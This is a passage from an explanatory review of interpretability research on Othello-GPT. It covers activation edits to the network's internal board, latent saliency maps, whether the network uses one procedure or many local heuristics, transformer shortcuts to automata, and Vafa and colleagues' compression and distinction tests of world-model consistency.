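*x* ← *x* − α ∂*L*(*p*(*x*), *B*′)/∂*x*

*B*′ is the edited board, *p*(*x*) is the probe's current output, *L* measures how far that output is from *B*′, and α sets the step size. After a number of steps, the probe's output matches *B*′. Li and colleagues made this edit after layer 4, ran layer 5, edited again, and continued to the last layer.

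One experiment included 1,000 edits that led to boards reachable by legal play and 1,000 that led to unreachable ones. The mean number of errors fell from 2.68 to 0.12 on the reachable boards and from 2.59 to 0.06 on the unreachable ones. Since errors come in pairs, a mean of 0.12 implies that at most 60 of the 1,000 cases had any errors.

The edited opening above is an unreachable board, because only two orders of play can fill C5, C6 and D6 in three moves, and both leave D5 black. Such boards are the harder test because they can't have occurred in training, so a network that had only linked familiar positions to replies would have learned no replies for them.

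The test is less decisive against local rules, because a board can be impossible even if every short line of squares on it is common. The rule "F5 is legal if E5 is yours and D5 is mine" works equally well on possible and impossible boards.

### Adding a single direction

Nanda was suspicious of the gradient method because it is so powerful. A search through 512 numbers might find a vector unlike anything the network normally produces that happens to give the right moves. The discovery that the board is linear in terms of "mine" and "yours" made a much simpler edit possible:

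*x*′ = *x* + α**d**

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg took the probe's direction **d** for a fact such as "D5 is mine", multiplied it by the strength of the edit, α, and added the result to the residual stream at each layer they edited, with no search. They also tried "erasing" discs by adding the direction for "empty".

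| Edit | Method | Mean errors, no edit | Mean errors, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | Gradient descent | 2.723 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc | Adding a direction | 2.723 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | Gradient descent | 2.73 | 0.11 |
| Erase a disc | Adding a direction | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Undo a capture | Subtracting the "flipped" direction | 1.686 | 0.486 |

The simple edit works at least as well as the complicated one, so the earlier result was probably not an artefact of the search. The result for erasing is surprising because the list still contains the move that filled the square, and in Othello a filled square never becomes empty again.

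The last row shows the effect of subtracting the separate direction for discs that the latest move flipped. This also shifts the predictions towards the edited board, though less cleanly. The direction may not be fully independent of the board, since a disc that the opponent has just flipped is always "yours" from the view of the player to move.

Later experiments repeated these results. Lee and colleagues edited 1,000 new cases and found almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. They tried ten strengths for each edited square, which makes low error counts easier to reach. *MetaOthello* extended the method to newly trained networks and other rules. In one variant a move flips only the outermost discs of a trapped line, and in another it removes the trapped discs. In networks trained on two sets of rules, directions from a probe for one game could edit the board in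 the other game nearly as well as that game's own directions.

Counting errors among the top *N* moves doesn't measure how much probability the network assigns to each move. In Nanda's first trials, which changed the vector after a single middle layer, the log probability of a newly legal move might rise from −11 to −4 (about 0.002% to 2%), while ordinary legal moves in those games stood at about −2 (14%). The newly legal move would pass the top-*N* test if every illegal move stayed below 2%, even though the network still gave it a much lower probability than other legal moves. Lee and colleagues used a slightly different test that counts every move with a probability above 1% as a prediction.

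### Side effects and whole-board edits

Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, trained a new copy of the network on five million random games and looked more closely at individual edits. One edit, made only after layer 4, flipped two discs. The network then gave roughly equal probability to the newly legal moves and almost none to the illegal ones.

In another edit, Baldwin changed A1 from white to black. This should have left the legal moves unchanged, but the network gave the legal move B4 a low probability. The probe's directions for A1 and B2 overlap, and the edit had turned B2 black as well. The network's predictions were correct for the board that the probe found after the edit, with both squares black. It is unclear whether the network itself mixes the two squares or the probe had picked up a correlation between them.

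Baldwin also replaced the network's representation of the whole board. Running the linear probe backwards turns a board position into a vector of 512 numbers, and Baldwin overwrote the residual stream with vectors made this way from positions in other games. This erases anything originally in the residual stream that the probe doesn't capture. The network still separated legal from illegal moves on the new board, though imperfectly.

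Across about 28,000 such replacements, the network gave the least probability to illegal moves when Baldwin overwrote the vector after layer 4 or 5. When the replacement came at an earlier layer, the following layers mostly restored the true board. At later layers, the new vector lacked results that the network needed to choose moves. The board alone therefore seems to be enough for the network to approximate the legal moves fairly well, although attention in later layers could still draw on the real game.

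Baldwin could also edit the network's representation of whose turn it is. In one position with White to move, Baldwin added the direction for "Black to play" after layer 1. The next few layers rebuilt the board from Black's point of view, with some mistakes. The network's predicted moves were almost right for Black, but included two illegal ones.

### Latent saliency maps

Li and colleagues also used interventions to explain single predictions. For a chosen move, they flipped each square of the encoded board in turn and recorded

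*S* = *p*₀ − *p*ₛ

where *p*₀ is the move's probability before the edit and *p*ₛ its probability after the edit to square *s*. Colouring each square by its value gives a latent saliency map, "latent" because it refers to the board inside the network and not to the list of moves.

In the synthetic model, the squares with high values were almost exactly those that make the move legal. In the championship model, many other squares also had high values. Li and colleagues attribute this to strategy, since a strong player's choice depends on the whole position. Some of it could also be noise, because probes recover that model's board less accurately and edits based on those probes are probably less precise.

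The maps can miss squares that matter, as Li and colleagues recognised. After D6, C6, C5, White can play C4 because it traps D4 against E4 and, independently, C5 against C6. Flipping D4 alone leaves the move legal, so a map could show D4 as unimportant.

A map can also make an irrelevant square look important. Turning D5 white raises the number of legal moves from two to six, so a perfect predictor would lower C4's probability from one half to one sixth, even though D5 doesn't affect whether C4 is legal. Hazineh and colleagues drew similar maps from the network's raw scores. Those maps should be less prone to this error because raw scores don't have to add up to a fixed total.

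### Why one edit is often not enough

Reliable editing usually takes several layers. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, they flipped C4 after layer 5, and the next layer flipped it back. The change lasted only after they repeated the edit in later layers. They explain that an edit changes the vector at the latest move, but the vectors at earlier moves still carry information about the true game, which attention keeps bringing in at later layers.

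Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg also had to edit enough layers before the predictions changed. They suggest that information from earlier layers survives the edit, or that the network repairs itself, as some language models do when researchers disable one of their parts. Nanda had noticed a possible case of self-repair, in which a change in the output of the last layer's neurons offset a change made earlier in the network. He suspected that the cause was dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step and so makes backups more likely to develop.

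The effect of an edit also depends on the layer. Li and colleagues argue that edits in the first few layers disturb a board that is not yet reliable, and that edits in the last few leave too little computation for the moves to change. Hazineh and colleagues tested edits one layer at a time in their own eight-layer network. They took two possible moves at the same point in a game, edited the activity after one of them to encode the board that would follow the other, and compared the resulting scores. The edits worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no apparent effect in the last two layers, although the probes there were about as accurate as anywhere, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to where the network uses the board. The network has presumably worked out its moves by those layers, and the board still encoded there is the kind of leftover that Nanda warned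 about.

Editing many layers at once weakens the argument, because the more of the computation a researcher overrides, the less the outcome reveals about how the network works without intervention. *MetaOthello* acknowledges that editing all eight layers may be a stronger intervention than necessary, and doesn't settle how much the network compensates for edits to one layer. But the single-layer edits by Nanda and Baldwin worked in a number of individual cases, so repeated editing can't fully explain the effect.

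### Moves settled before the board

If the network always worked out the board before the moves, the board should be complete at an earlier layer. To test this, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg applied their probes after each layer and noted the first layer at which all 64 squares were correct. They also applied the network's final set of weighted sums after each layer, skipping the remaining layers, and noted the first layer at which every legal move ranked above every illegal one.

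Early in the game, the probes usually found a fully correct board in an earlier layer than the one where the network first had all the legal moves right. From about move 30, the halfway point, this order was sometimes reversed, and the reversal became more common as the game went on. In a growing share of late positions, the probes found no fully correct board at any layer.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because one wrong disc in a far corner makes the board count as incomplete, even if no legal move depends on that disc. The researchers therefore tried two looser standards, one requiring only 90% of the squares to be correct and the other requiring only the squares that make the legal moves legal. Under both standards, the network still often computed the legal moves before the board late in the game.

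A shortcut could explain this. As the board fills up, each remaining empty square is more likely to be a legal move. The network might do well by combining "this square is empty" with a crude cue, such as whether the square is on the edge or has the player's own discs around it. Hazineh and colleagues found that their single-layer edits had little effect late in the game, and suggested that the network might rely only on surface statistics at that stage.

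The encoded board still affects the network's late moves, even where the network could apparently have found them without it. When Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg repeated their interventions on 1,000 positions after move 30, the mean number of errors fell from 1.988 to 0.112, almost as low as for the games in general. A failed edit to a single layer is compatible with this result, since edits to several layers may succeed where an edit to one fails.

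Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg offer two explanations. According to their multiple circuits hypothesis, the network has more than one way to make a prediction from the list of moves. One uses the board, and others are simpler and become useful late in the game. The alternative is gradual refinement, in which early layers make a rough guess at the legal moves and later layers use the board to correct it.

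There is clear evidence that the network refines its answers. If one reads off a prediction after the first layer, the top choice is illegal 21.5% of the time, and about six squares of the network's board are still wrong. The illegal rate falls to 4.9% after the fifth layer and 0.1% after the eighth. The board also improves over the layers, and the probes' directions stay similar across layers, as one would expect if each layer adjusted the same running estimate. But the two explanations overlap, because a simple circuit that bypasses the board could supply the rough early guess that later layers refine.

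It is also unclear whether the network computes the board less accurately late in the game because shortcuts make accuracy unnecessary, or whether it learned shortcuts because an accurate board is too hard to compute after so many captures. Changing one square can't tell us which. A more direct test would be to remove the board from the network's activity late in the game and measure how many of its predictions are still legal.

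The synthetic model uses its encoded board to choose moves, since changing the board changes the moves as the rules require, even on boards that no game could produce. The model may also have other ways of choosing a move. The edits don't show how the network computes the board, because they replace the value for D5 without changing the steps that produced it. They would work just as well if the network had a separate rule for every square.

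## Does the network work out the board by one procedure or by many local rules?

A programmer would work out an Othello position with a loop that applies the same capture rule to each move in turn. To find out whether Othello-GPT contains anything like this, researchers have to trace how individual attention heads and neurons produce the board state that the probes decode.

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) examined this question for the synthetic model in an interim report, *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*. Their best guess was that the network adds up the outputs of many independent rules, each tied to a small part of the board, rather than following a single procedure. They had traced only a few of these rules, and they wrote that "we cannot rule out that it also learns a single succinct algorithm".

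The network can find the occupied squares without guesswork. According to *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a working note behind the report, the vector for the latest move marks that move's square as occupied, and some attention heads in the first layer bring in the same information from earlier moves. Working out the colours is harder, and Lin and colleagues found rules for this that are sometimes wrong.

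### A rule that is sometimes wrong

Their main example is L1N421, which is neuron 421 in layer 1. They count layers from 0, so this is the second of the eight layers. They also count columns from 0, so their A4, B4, C4 and D4 are the squares that Li and colleagues call A5, B5, C5 and D5. These four squares run down one column from the top edge to the centre.

If A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are both occupied, L1N421 pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" (the researchers write "theirs"). This rule is a reasonable guess. If Black has just played A4, any disc the move captured is "yours" from White's point of view. A disc on the top edge can capture only sideways, straight down or diagonally down, and if B4 and C4 are occupied, there is a fair chance that the move captured discs down the column.

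But the neuron does not check who owned those discs, or whether a black disc further down encloses them. If Black's move captured only discs along the top row, and the column below holds only white discs, then B4 and C4 stay white. They are "mine" for White, but the neuron pushes the network toward the wrong label for both squares.

The working note *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* reports the neuron's behavior in a sample of 50 games. In 13 of them, B4 or C4 did not hold a "yours" disc after A4 was played. In six of these 13, one of the two squares was empty and the neuron did not fire, as the rule requires. In the other seven, it fired although at least one of the squares was "mine". The neuron therefore fired in 44 games, and both squares were "yours" in 37 of those (84%).

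The later layers corrected all seven mistakes. The table shows the layers at which a probe assigned the square to the wrong player, gave no clear answer (neither player had a probability above 80%), and first gave the right answer.

| Game | Move (from 0) | Square | Wrong ("yours") | Unclear | Right ("mine") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35 | C4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 12 | 50 | C4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 23 | 25 | B4 and C4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
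| 26 | 11 | B4 | 0 | 1, 2 | 3 |
| 26 | 11 | C4 | | 0, 1, 2 | 3 |
| 32 | 54 | C4 | | 0, 1, 2 | 3 |
| 39 | 57 | C4 | 0 | 1, 2 | 3 |
| 47 | 40 | C4 | | 0 | 1 |

In game 23, for example, both squares still had the wrong owner after layer 2 and the right one after layer 4. L1N421 can't be the only source of error, because in games 26 and 39 the wrong answer was already there after layer 0, before this neuron had acted. In game 47, other parts of the network outweighed it within the same layer.

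The note also traces how the neuron detects that B4 is occupied. Layer 0 neuron L0N260 responds when A4 has been played and helps switch L1N421 on. Another neuron, L0N377, fires when A4 is played before B4 has appeared in the move list, and switches L1N421 off. Three attention heads carry information about B4 forward from the point in the list where it was played. The researcher assumed that a similar mechanism checks C4, but did not look for it.

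This rule uses only information from the list of moves, namely which move came last and which squares have already been played. We would expect features like these if the network relied on heuristics. But the rule's output goes into the network's internal representation of the board.

The researcher found L1N421 by looking for an early case where the probe's reading of the board changed sharply from one layer to the next. At move 5 of the first game, the probe gave no clear reading for C4 after layer 0 and correctly gave "yours" after layer 1. L1N421 supplied about 37% of that change, and the move at A4 accounted for about 60% of the neuron's activity, so the rule explains about 22% of one change on one square. Two other neurons, which also respond rarely and push several squares in the same column towards "yours", supplied another 30%. This is the pattern a bag of heuristics should produce,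 but it is only one case, and the note leaves the claim about the whole board as a conjecture.

Lin and colleagues add that the rule does not generalise to other places on the board. L1N421 covers only one column, whereas a programmer's capture rule would treat A3 and the squares below it the same way as A4 and the squares below that.

They also tracked the whole board through the layers and found that the values for individual squares often rose and fell several times between layers 0 and 4 before settling around layer 5. One would expect this if the network combined many unreliable rules whose errors partly offset each other. This is weaker evidence than the single neuron, though, because the probe had been trained on layer 6, and a probe fitted to each layer might have shown fewer fluctuations.

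### From the board to the legal moves

The second half of the computation looks much tidier. Lin and colleagues define a "pattern" as a single line of discs that is enough to make a move legal. From the corner A0, for instance, a line can run in three directions and trap one to six discs in each, which makes 18 patterns. They count 1,036 patterns on the whole board.

They then treated each neuron as a detector that is "on" when its activity exceeds a threshold, and asked whether it was on exactly when one of a group of patterns was present. They scored this with F1, which combines two proportions:

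F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

*P*, the precision, is the share of the neuron's "on" positions in which a pattern is present. *R*, the recall, is the share of positions with a pattern in which the neuron is on. A neuron that was always on would have perfect recall, but if the patterns occurred in a tenth of positions, its precision would be 0.1 and its F1 0.18.

Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons had an F1 score above 0.99 for patterns that make one particular move legal. The neurons in layers 4 to 6 that met this threshold covered 75.2% of all patterns, and the figure rose to 90.6% when the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.9.

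The true coverage may be higher still. The total of 1,036 patterns includes 76 for moves to the four centre squares, which are never empty, so only 960 patterns can make a move legal. If the percentages are out of 1,036, the neurons cover 81% of the 960 usable patterns under the strict criterion and 98% under the loose one.

To test whether these neurons matter, Lin and colleagues switched them off, or ablated them, in games where one of their patterns was present. For neurons in layers 3 to 6, on average, the probability of the corresponding move fell by 1.5 percentage points and that of each other square rose by 0.03. The effect is specific but small, as one would expect if several neurons support each move.

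In layer 7, the last, switching off the pattern neurons had the opposite effect and raised the move's probability by 15 percentage points on average, so these neurons normally lower the probability of legal moves. Lin and colleagues suggest that this comes from the training data, in which every legal move is equally likely. A move that is legal along three lines would otherwise tend to score higher than one that is legal along a single line, so the network has to even out their scores.

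Some neurons, which Lin and colleagues call clock neurons, respond to the stage of the game and hardly at all to the moves played. Knowing the move number helps a predictor that is unsure of the board, because corners can't be legal in the first few moves and edge squares become more likely to be legal later. Clock neurons could therefore be part of the simpler methods that Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg suspected the network uses late in the game. Lin and colleagues had not established how the network uses these neurons.

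### What eight layers allow

The most important reply to the report came in a reader's comment, which questioned whether a network of this shape could do much better. In a loop, each new board depends on the one before it:

*b*ₜ = δ(*b*ₜ₋₁, *m*ₜ)

where *b*ₜ is the board after move *t*, *m*ₜ is the move and δ is the capture rule. A transformer can't run this loop for long. When it processes a move, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, at this move or at previous ones. Suppose layer 3 finished the board for move 20. At move 21, the first layer that could read that finished board would be layer 4. The board for move 22 would then have to wait for layer 5, and after layer 7 the network has no layers left. A game can last 60 moves.

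The network can therefore take only an unfinished board from earlier moves. According to the comment, this rules out a separate component that works out all the flips, since it would need its own past results as input. A network could conceivably complete the top half of the board first and then the bottom half, but much of it would go unused whenever play was confined to one half. Eight layers may not be able to do much better than produce a board that is probably right and improves from layer to layer.

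The comment also argues that finding a neuron that serves only one column is weak evidence against a general rule. A transformer applies the same weights at every place in the list of moves, but it doesn't share weights in this way across the squares of the board, which are all packed into one vector. Even if it had "learned" a general capture rule, it would need different neurons to carry out the check for each square and direction.

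Another reader compared this to compiling a program. A short program for finding legal moves might consist of a few nested loops, but someone who watched the processor run it would see only a long series of local checks. If the checks all ran at once, the observer couldn't infer the loops from their order either. On this view, the network would contain a compact algorithm, written out in full, if a short description could generate the whole list of rules. For example, the rule for each square might be a shifted or rotated copy of the rule for the others.

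*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) had already studied the problem for any system with a finite number of states in which each input changes the state by a fixed rule, as a move changes an Othello board. It defined a shortcut as a solution that gets the right state with far fewer layers than there are inputs. It proved that a shortcut always exists, since a number of layers proportional to log *T* is enough for *T* inputs.

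One method combines the changes from individual moves before applying them to any state. The first layers work out the joint effect of moves 1 and 2, of moves 3 and 4, and so on. The next layers combine these pairs into groups of four, then eight. Six rounds of doubling cover 64 moves, so a 60-move game of Othello might seem to fit into eight layers.

The shortcut requires a very wide network, because to combine two moves without knowing the position, the network must represent what they would do in every possible position. In the general construction of Liu and colleagues, the size of the network's vectors grows with the number of states, and the number of neurons grows with the square of that number. Three possible contents for each of 64 squares give up to 3^64 boards, or about 3 × 10^30. Most of them could never arise, but Othello-GPT has only 512 numbers in its vector and 2,048 neurons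 in each layer, which is far too few for an exact shortcut of this general kind. The theorem doesn't settle whether a more efficient shortcut could exploit the structure of the game.

Liu and colleagues also trained transformers with up to 16 layers to track 19 such systems over sequences of 100 inputs. For every system, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences. The networks also did well when they were never given the state and had to predict only some consequence of it, which is closer to Othello-GPT's situation.

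But the learned shortcuts were unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. One task was to report whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of 1s. A recurrent network, which carries a state forward step by step, can do this by switching its state between odd and even at each 1. The transformers behaved as though they counted all the 1s and then looked up whether the total was odd. They made mistakes when the total had been rare in training, while recurrent networks made none.

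The dispute over Othello-GPT tends to confuse two meanings of "shortcut". Liu and colleagues use the word for computational shortcuts, which are "perfectly valid ways to represent recurrent computations" and, when complete, always give the right answer. A statistical shortcut works only because of regularities in the data. The two overlap when a network learns a computational shortcut incompletely, because the network then depends on intermediate quantities, such as the count of 1s, that covered only a limited range in training. The neuron L1N421 relies on an intermediate quantity of this kind, whether B4 and C4 are occupied, instead of the colours that the capture rule needs.

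Spare capacity, as well as limited depth, could explain the bag of heuristics. Lin and colleagues worried that Othello-GPT, with 25 million parameters, is much too large for its task and so can store rules that a smaller network would have to compress. They proposed training networks of different sizes. A smaller network should have more general rules if spare capacity is the cause, but if the cause is limited depth, the network would instead need more layers or a way to carry a board forward from move to move.

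Transformers can learn compact procedures for some tasks. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using 60% of all possible pairs. It first learned the training pairs but failed on the rest, then much later became nearly perfect on both. By then, its output scores followed a few regular wave patterns that depended on the sum of the two numbers, as they would if it were applying a general rule. However, adding two numbers doesn't require a long chain of steps that depend on one another.

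### Copying colours from earlier moves

In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) looked for a mechanism that works across the whole board. He started with the attention heads that follow only one player's moves. These heads attend in almost the same way in every game and typically give less weight to earlier moves.

He proposed that these heads form a "previous color circuit", which copies each disc's colour from the boards the network has computed for earlier moves. The heads copy most strongly from moves that flipped the disc. A disc keeps the colour it took at its most recent flip, so a weighted average that favours recent flips will usually give the right colour. The neurons then only have to place the new disc and apply the latest captures.

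In one of his examples, the network's board at position 19 in the list had the wrong colour for D3 after layer 0. The disc there had been flipped to black at position 16, but the boards for later moves did not show the flip. The attention heads in layer 1 brought in information about the flip from position 16 and corrected the colour. A single neuron in the same layer, L1N1411, then detected that the latest move had captured the disc again.

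This resembles one of the shortcuts that Liu and colleagues describe. They considered a marker that moves left and right along a line with a wall at each end. A two-layer transformer can find the last time the marker hit a wall and count from there, instead of following every step. In Othello, the last flip corresponds to the last wall hit. But the network has to know what each earlier move flipped, and that depends on the boards before it. Each layer can only build on the partly corrected boards left by the previous layer. Maar found that at every layer the board was very accurate up to some point in the game and then deteriorated, which is consistent with the network running out of layers.

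Maar measured how much of the attention output his circuit explains. He kept only the information about colours and flips in the network's activity, passed it through the attention heads, and compared the resulting board with the one the heads normally produce. Over 64,000 games, the two boards agreed on 81.8% of occupied squares, and on up to 97% for some combinations of layer, square and move number. When he kept only the information about flips, they agreed on 76.8%. Random guessing between two colours would be right half the time, so the circuit explains a good deal, but Maar calls it a rough approximation.

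After seeing neurons such as L1N1411, he expected to find one or more for each possible capture, but his second experiment did not support this. He defined a rule by the disc at the far end of the line, the direction, and the number of discs trapped, then assigned a neuron to a rule if it was clearly more active when the rule applied. For each move, he kept the neurons for the rules that applied and replaced every other neuron's activity with its average. If he was right, the network should still have flipped the correct discs. It did no better than when he replaced every neuron, except in later layers, where so many neurons counted as relevant that he was replacing few of them.

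Maar takes this as mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules. He notes that he tested one narrow family of rules, that his criterion for matching neurons to rules was loose, and that his code may have contained a bug. His rules are also much more exact than the one Lin and colleagues found in neuron L1N421, which responds to occupied squares and ignores the disc at the far end. A network made entirely of such neurons would probably fail Maar's test too. The result is evidence against the idea that each capture has its own neuron, but weaker evidence against a large set of overlapping, partly wrong rules, because removing most of those rules would also remove the corrections.

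He also got an unexpected result when he removed the direct contribution of the six middle layers to the last layer's neurons, leaving them only the output of layer 0 and of the last layer's attention heads. The network's top choice was illegal 0.061% of the time, compared with 0.007% normally. The pattern neurons in those six layers must therefore have much of their effect through the final attention heads, so describing each one as adding directly to the final scores is incomplete.

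### Finding the rules automatically

Tracing neurons by hand is slow, and researchers tend to write up the ones that make sense. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (by Karvonen, Rager and others) reduces both problems by applying one method to every neuron. It fits a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, to predict the neuron's activity from the true contents of the board, the latest move and the discs that move flipped. Each prediction takes at most four questions. A typical result is "C0 is empty, D1 is yours and E2 is mine", a diagonal pattern that makes C0 a legal move.

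In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%. Rule-like neurons were most common in layers 5 and 6. The other neurons may follow rules too long for a tree of this size to express, or may work only in groups. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced the well-explained neurons with the outputs of their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed those neurons instead.

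They then tested individual patterns. For each square, they chose two lines that could make the move legal and switched off the neurons that their trees linked to one of those lines. If the trees are right, the model's prediction of the move should get worse when the move is legal along that line, and much less so when it is legal only along the other. The results below leave out the 12 playable squares next to the centre, where the neurons' roles seemed to overlap more.

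| Effect on the move's probability | Legal along the targeted line | Legal along the other line |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
| Fell below 5% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Fell below 1% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The difference is tenfold for near-total drops in the move's probability but only twofold for the average drop. In most cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability even without the neurons supposed to detect it. The researchers conclude that the network has other mechanisms that their trees don't capture.

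Rules may not always become clearer in later layers. In a 2026 thesis, Zhang found the reverse in a transformer trained on a six-by-six version of the game. He examined features rather than single neurons, extracting them with two methods that re-express a layer's activity as a large set of components, few of which are active at once. With one method, the share of features that matched a readable rule with an F1 above 0.99 fell from 58.1% in layer 0 to 1.8% in layer 5. With the other, it fell from 35.8% to 6.8%. The smaller board, the use of features instead of neurons, and the much stricter threshold could all contribute to the disagreement. A feature can also fail such a test because nobody has supplied the right vocabulary to describe it, which Zhang considers the main obstacle.

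### Many rules, one board

The bag-of-heuristics report has become a standard argument against world models. Melanie Mitchell (2025) gives a careful version in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*. She and her colleagues tried and failed to disprove the linear results of Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, and she accepts that the network encodes the board and uses it. But she thinks a world model should also be abstract and easy to use. She argues that if Lin and colleagues are right, Othello-GPT is more like Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions by piling circles on circles, than like an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system.

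This argument concerns how the network works out the board, and gives no reason to doubt that the board is there. L1N421 pushes three squares towards "yours", along the same directions that probes read and that researchers edit to change the predicted moves. Most of the rules found in layers 5 and 6 use the contents of squares as input, including the colours that result from captures. If one set of rules produces a board and another set uses it, the network has an internal board by any ordinary standard, however untidy the rules are.

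The rules also seem to share a single record of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* reports that a linear probe read the board after layer 5 with 99.4% accuracy. When the researchers deleted the directions that probe used and trained a second probe on what remained, its accuracy was 33%, which they describe as chance. Always answering "empty" would do better on an ordinary count, so the figure probably gives the three possible answers equal weight. If each group of rules kept a separate record of the position, the second probe should have found one of the others, unless they were stored in a form that no linear probe can read.

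Freeborn gives a simple example of local pieces forming a coherent whole. He trained a network on numbers describing individual points in and around a ring-shaped surface, and gave it no information about the overall shape. The network's output consists of flat patches, none with a hole, that join at their edges to form a closed surface with exactly one hole. He argues that neural networks often have real but "fractured" understanding of this kind, in which the whole is right but each fragment of competence is reliable only locally.

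Mitchell's two other requirements are ease of use and abstraction. The board is easy to use in at least one sense, since later layers can read any square with a weighted sum. The network falls short on abstraction. Mitchell points out that its rules would be no help on a ten-by-ten board. That test is harsh, because Othello-GPT has a vocabulary of 60 squares and could not take the moves as input, but neuron L1N421's rule does not carry over even to the next column of the board it was trained on.

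The evidence for a bag of heuristics is also uneven across the network. The neurons that turn a board into legal moves cover nearly all the patterns defined by the rules of the game, and these patterns share the same form. A short program could generate them all, so this half of the network looks much like the ordinary capture rule written out case by case. For the step from moves to board, researchers have one well-traced rule that is wrong about a sixth of the time, an approximate account of how attention copies colours, and a failed attempt to find clean capture neurons. Nobody has yet shown whether a short description could also generate the rules the network uses for this step.

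If the network uses a bag of heuristics, each only usually right, it should fail when an unusual position makes many rules give wrong answers at once and too few layers remain to correct them. Lin and colleagues suggested that this might explain the 0.01% of cases in which the network's top choice is illegal. They proposed examining those errors but had not yet done so.

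## Does the network behave as if there were one underlying board?

A network can represent the board and still treat the same position differently depending on the moves that led to it. The sequences D6, C6, C5 and C5, C6, D6 produce the same position. If Othello-GPT uses different unreliable rules to compute the position after each sequence, it might allow different next moves, or allow the same next move and then differ on a later one.

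Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, devised two tests of such consistency that use only a network's predictions. They applied the tests to both versions of Othello-GPT and to networks they had trained on taxi routes through Manhattan.

### Why legal moves are not enough

Vafa and colleagues describe a game as a finite automaton, a system with a finite number of states in which the current state determines which moves are legal and which state each move leads to. They prove that a network has fully recovered the automaton if it accepts exactly the legal moves after every possible list of moves. They use a simplified version of Connect-4 to show that a network can be right 99% of the time and still have recovered none of the automaton.

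In this version, two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for *n* discs, until the board is full. Lines of four don't matter, and a move is legal if its column has space. The state is the number of discs in each column.

Now take a predictor that ignores the game and picks one of the seven columns at random. It can only go wrong when at least one column is full. Each column can hold from 0 to *n* discs, so there are (*n* + 1)^7 positions, and in *n*^7 of them no column is full. With *n* = 1,000, the share of positions in which every guess is legal is

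(1000 / 1001)^7 ≈ 0.993

The predictor contains no information about the board, yet its move is certain to be legal in more than 99% of positions.

A test of the next move alone is harder to pass by chance in Othello, because only some squares are legal at any time. An untrained copy of Othello-GPT nearly always chose an illegal one. But different Othello boards can also have the same legal moves, so the test can miss cases where the network confuses them.

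The remedy comes from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about automata. If two states are really different, some sequence of moves, possibly a long one, is legal from one and illegal from the other. Suppose a board has seven columns and six rows, and column 1 holds three discs on one board and four on another, with the other columns empty on both. Every column is a legal next move on both boards. The difference appears only if the players drop three more discs into column 1, which is legal on the first board and illegal on the second.

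### Compression and distinction

The theorem suggests two requirements. The first, which Vafa and colleagues call compression, is that the network should allow exactly the same continuations after any two lists of moves that lead to the same state. The second, which they call distinction, is that when two lists lead to different states, the continuations the network allows should differ as they do under the rules of the game.

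A trained network gives every move at least a tiny probability, so the researchers counted a move as allowed only if its probability was above a threshold, usually 1%. To test compression, they took two lists that end in the same state and sampled 30 complete continuations after the first list, using only moves above the threshold. The pair passed only if every move in those continuations was also above the threshold after the second list.

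Distinction has two scores, recall and precision. Some continuations are legal after the first list of moves but not after the second. Recall is the share of these that the network allows after the first list and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the distinctions the network draws that are correct. The random Connect-4 player has a recall of zero because it never rejects anything.

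The result of the compression test depends on the length of the continuations compared. One of the taxi networks always passed when the researchers compared only the next turn, but passed only half the time when they compared whole routes.

### The two versions of Othello-GPT

For Othello, Vafa and colleagues simulated 1,000 random games and picked boards that at least two games had reached by different routes. Random games usually diverge early, so most of these boards must come from the opening. But the continuations run to the end of the game, so a typical pair of routes had to match on well over a thousand moves to pass.

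| Network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship model | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic model | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Perfect score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The synthetic model is close to perfect on all three scores. The championship model failed the compression test on essentially every board.

The researchers also tested both models with detours. Each model plays a game by always choosing its most probable move, but with some probability the researchers replace that move with either a random legal move or the model's least probable legal move. The table shows the percentage of games in which the model never chose an illegal move.

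| Moves replaced | Synthetic, random | Synthetic, lowest-rated | Championship, random | Championship, lowest-rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1% | 99 | 98 | 66 | 70 |
| 10% | 97 | 99 | 5 | 1 |
| 25% | 97 | 96 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 99 | 97 | 1 | 0 |

If each move has a 1% chance of being replaced at random, about 55% of 60-move games contain no replacement, since 0.99^60 ≈ 0.55. A third of the championship model's games failed at this rate, so roughly three quarters of the games with at least one replacement must have gone wrong. The synthetic model kept playing legally when half the moves were replaced, even with the moves it had rated lowest.

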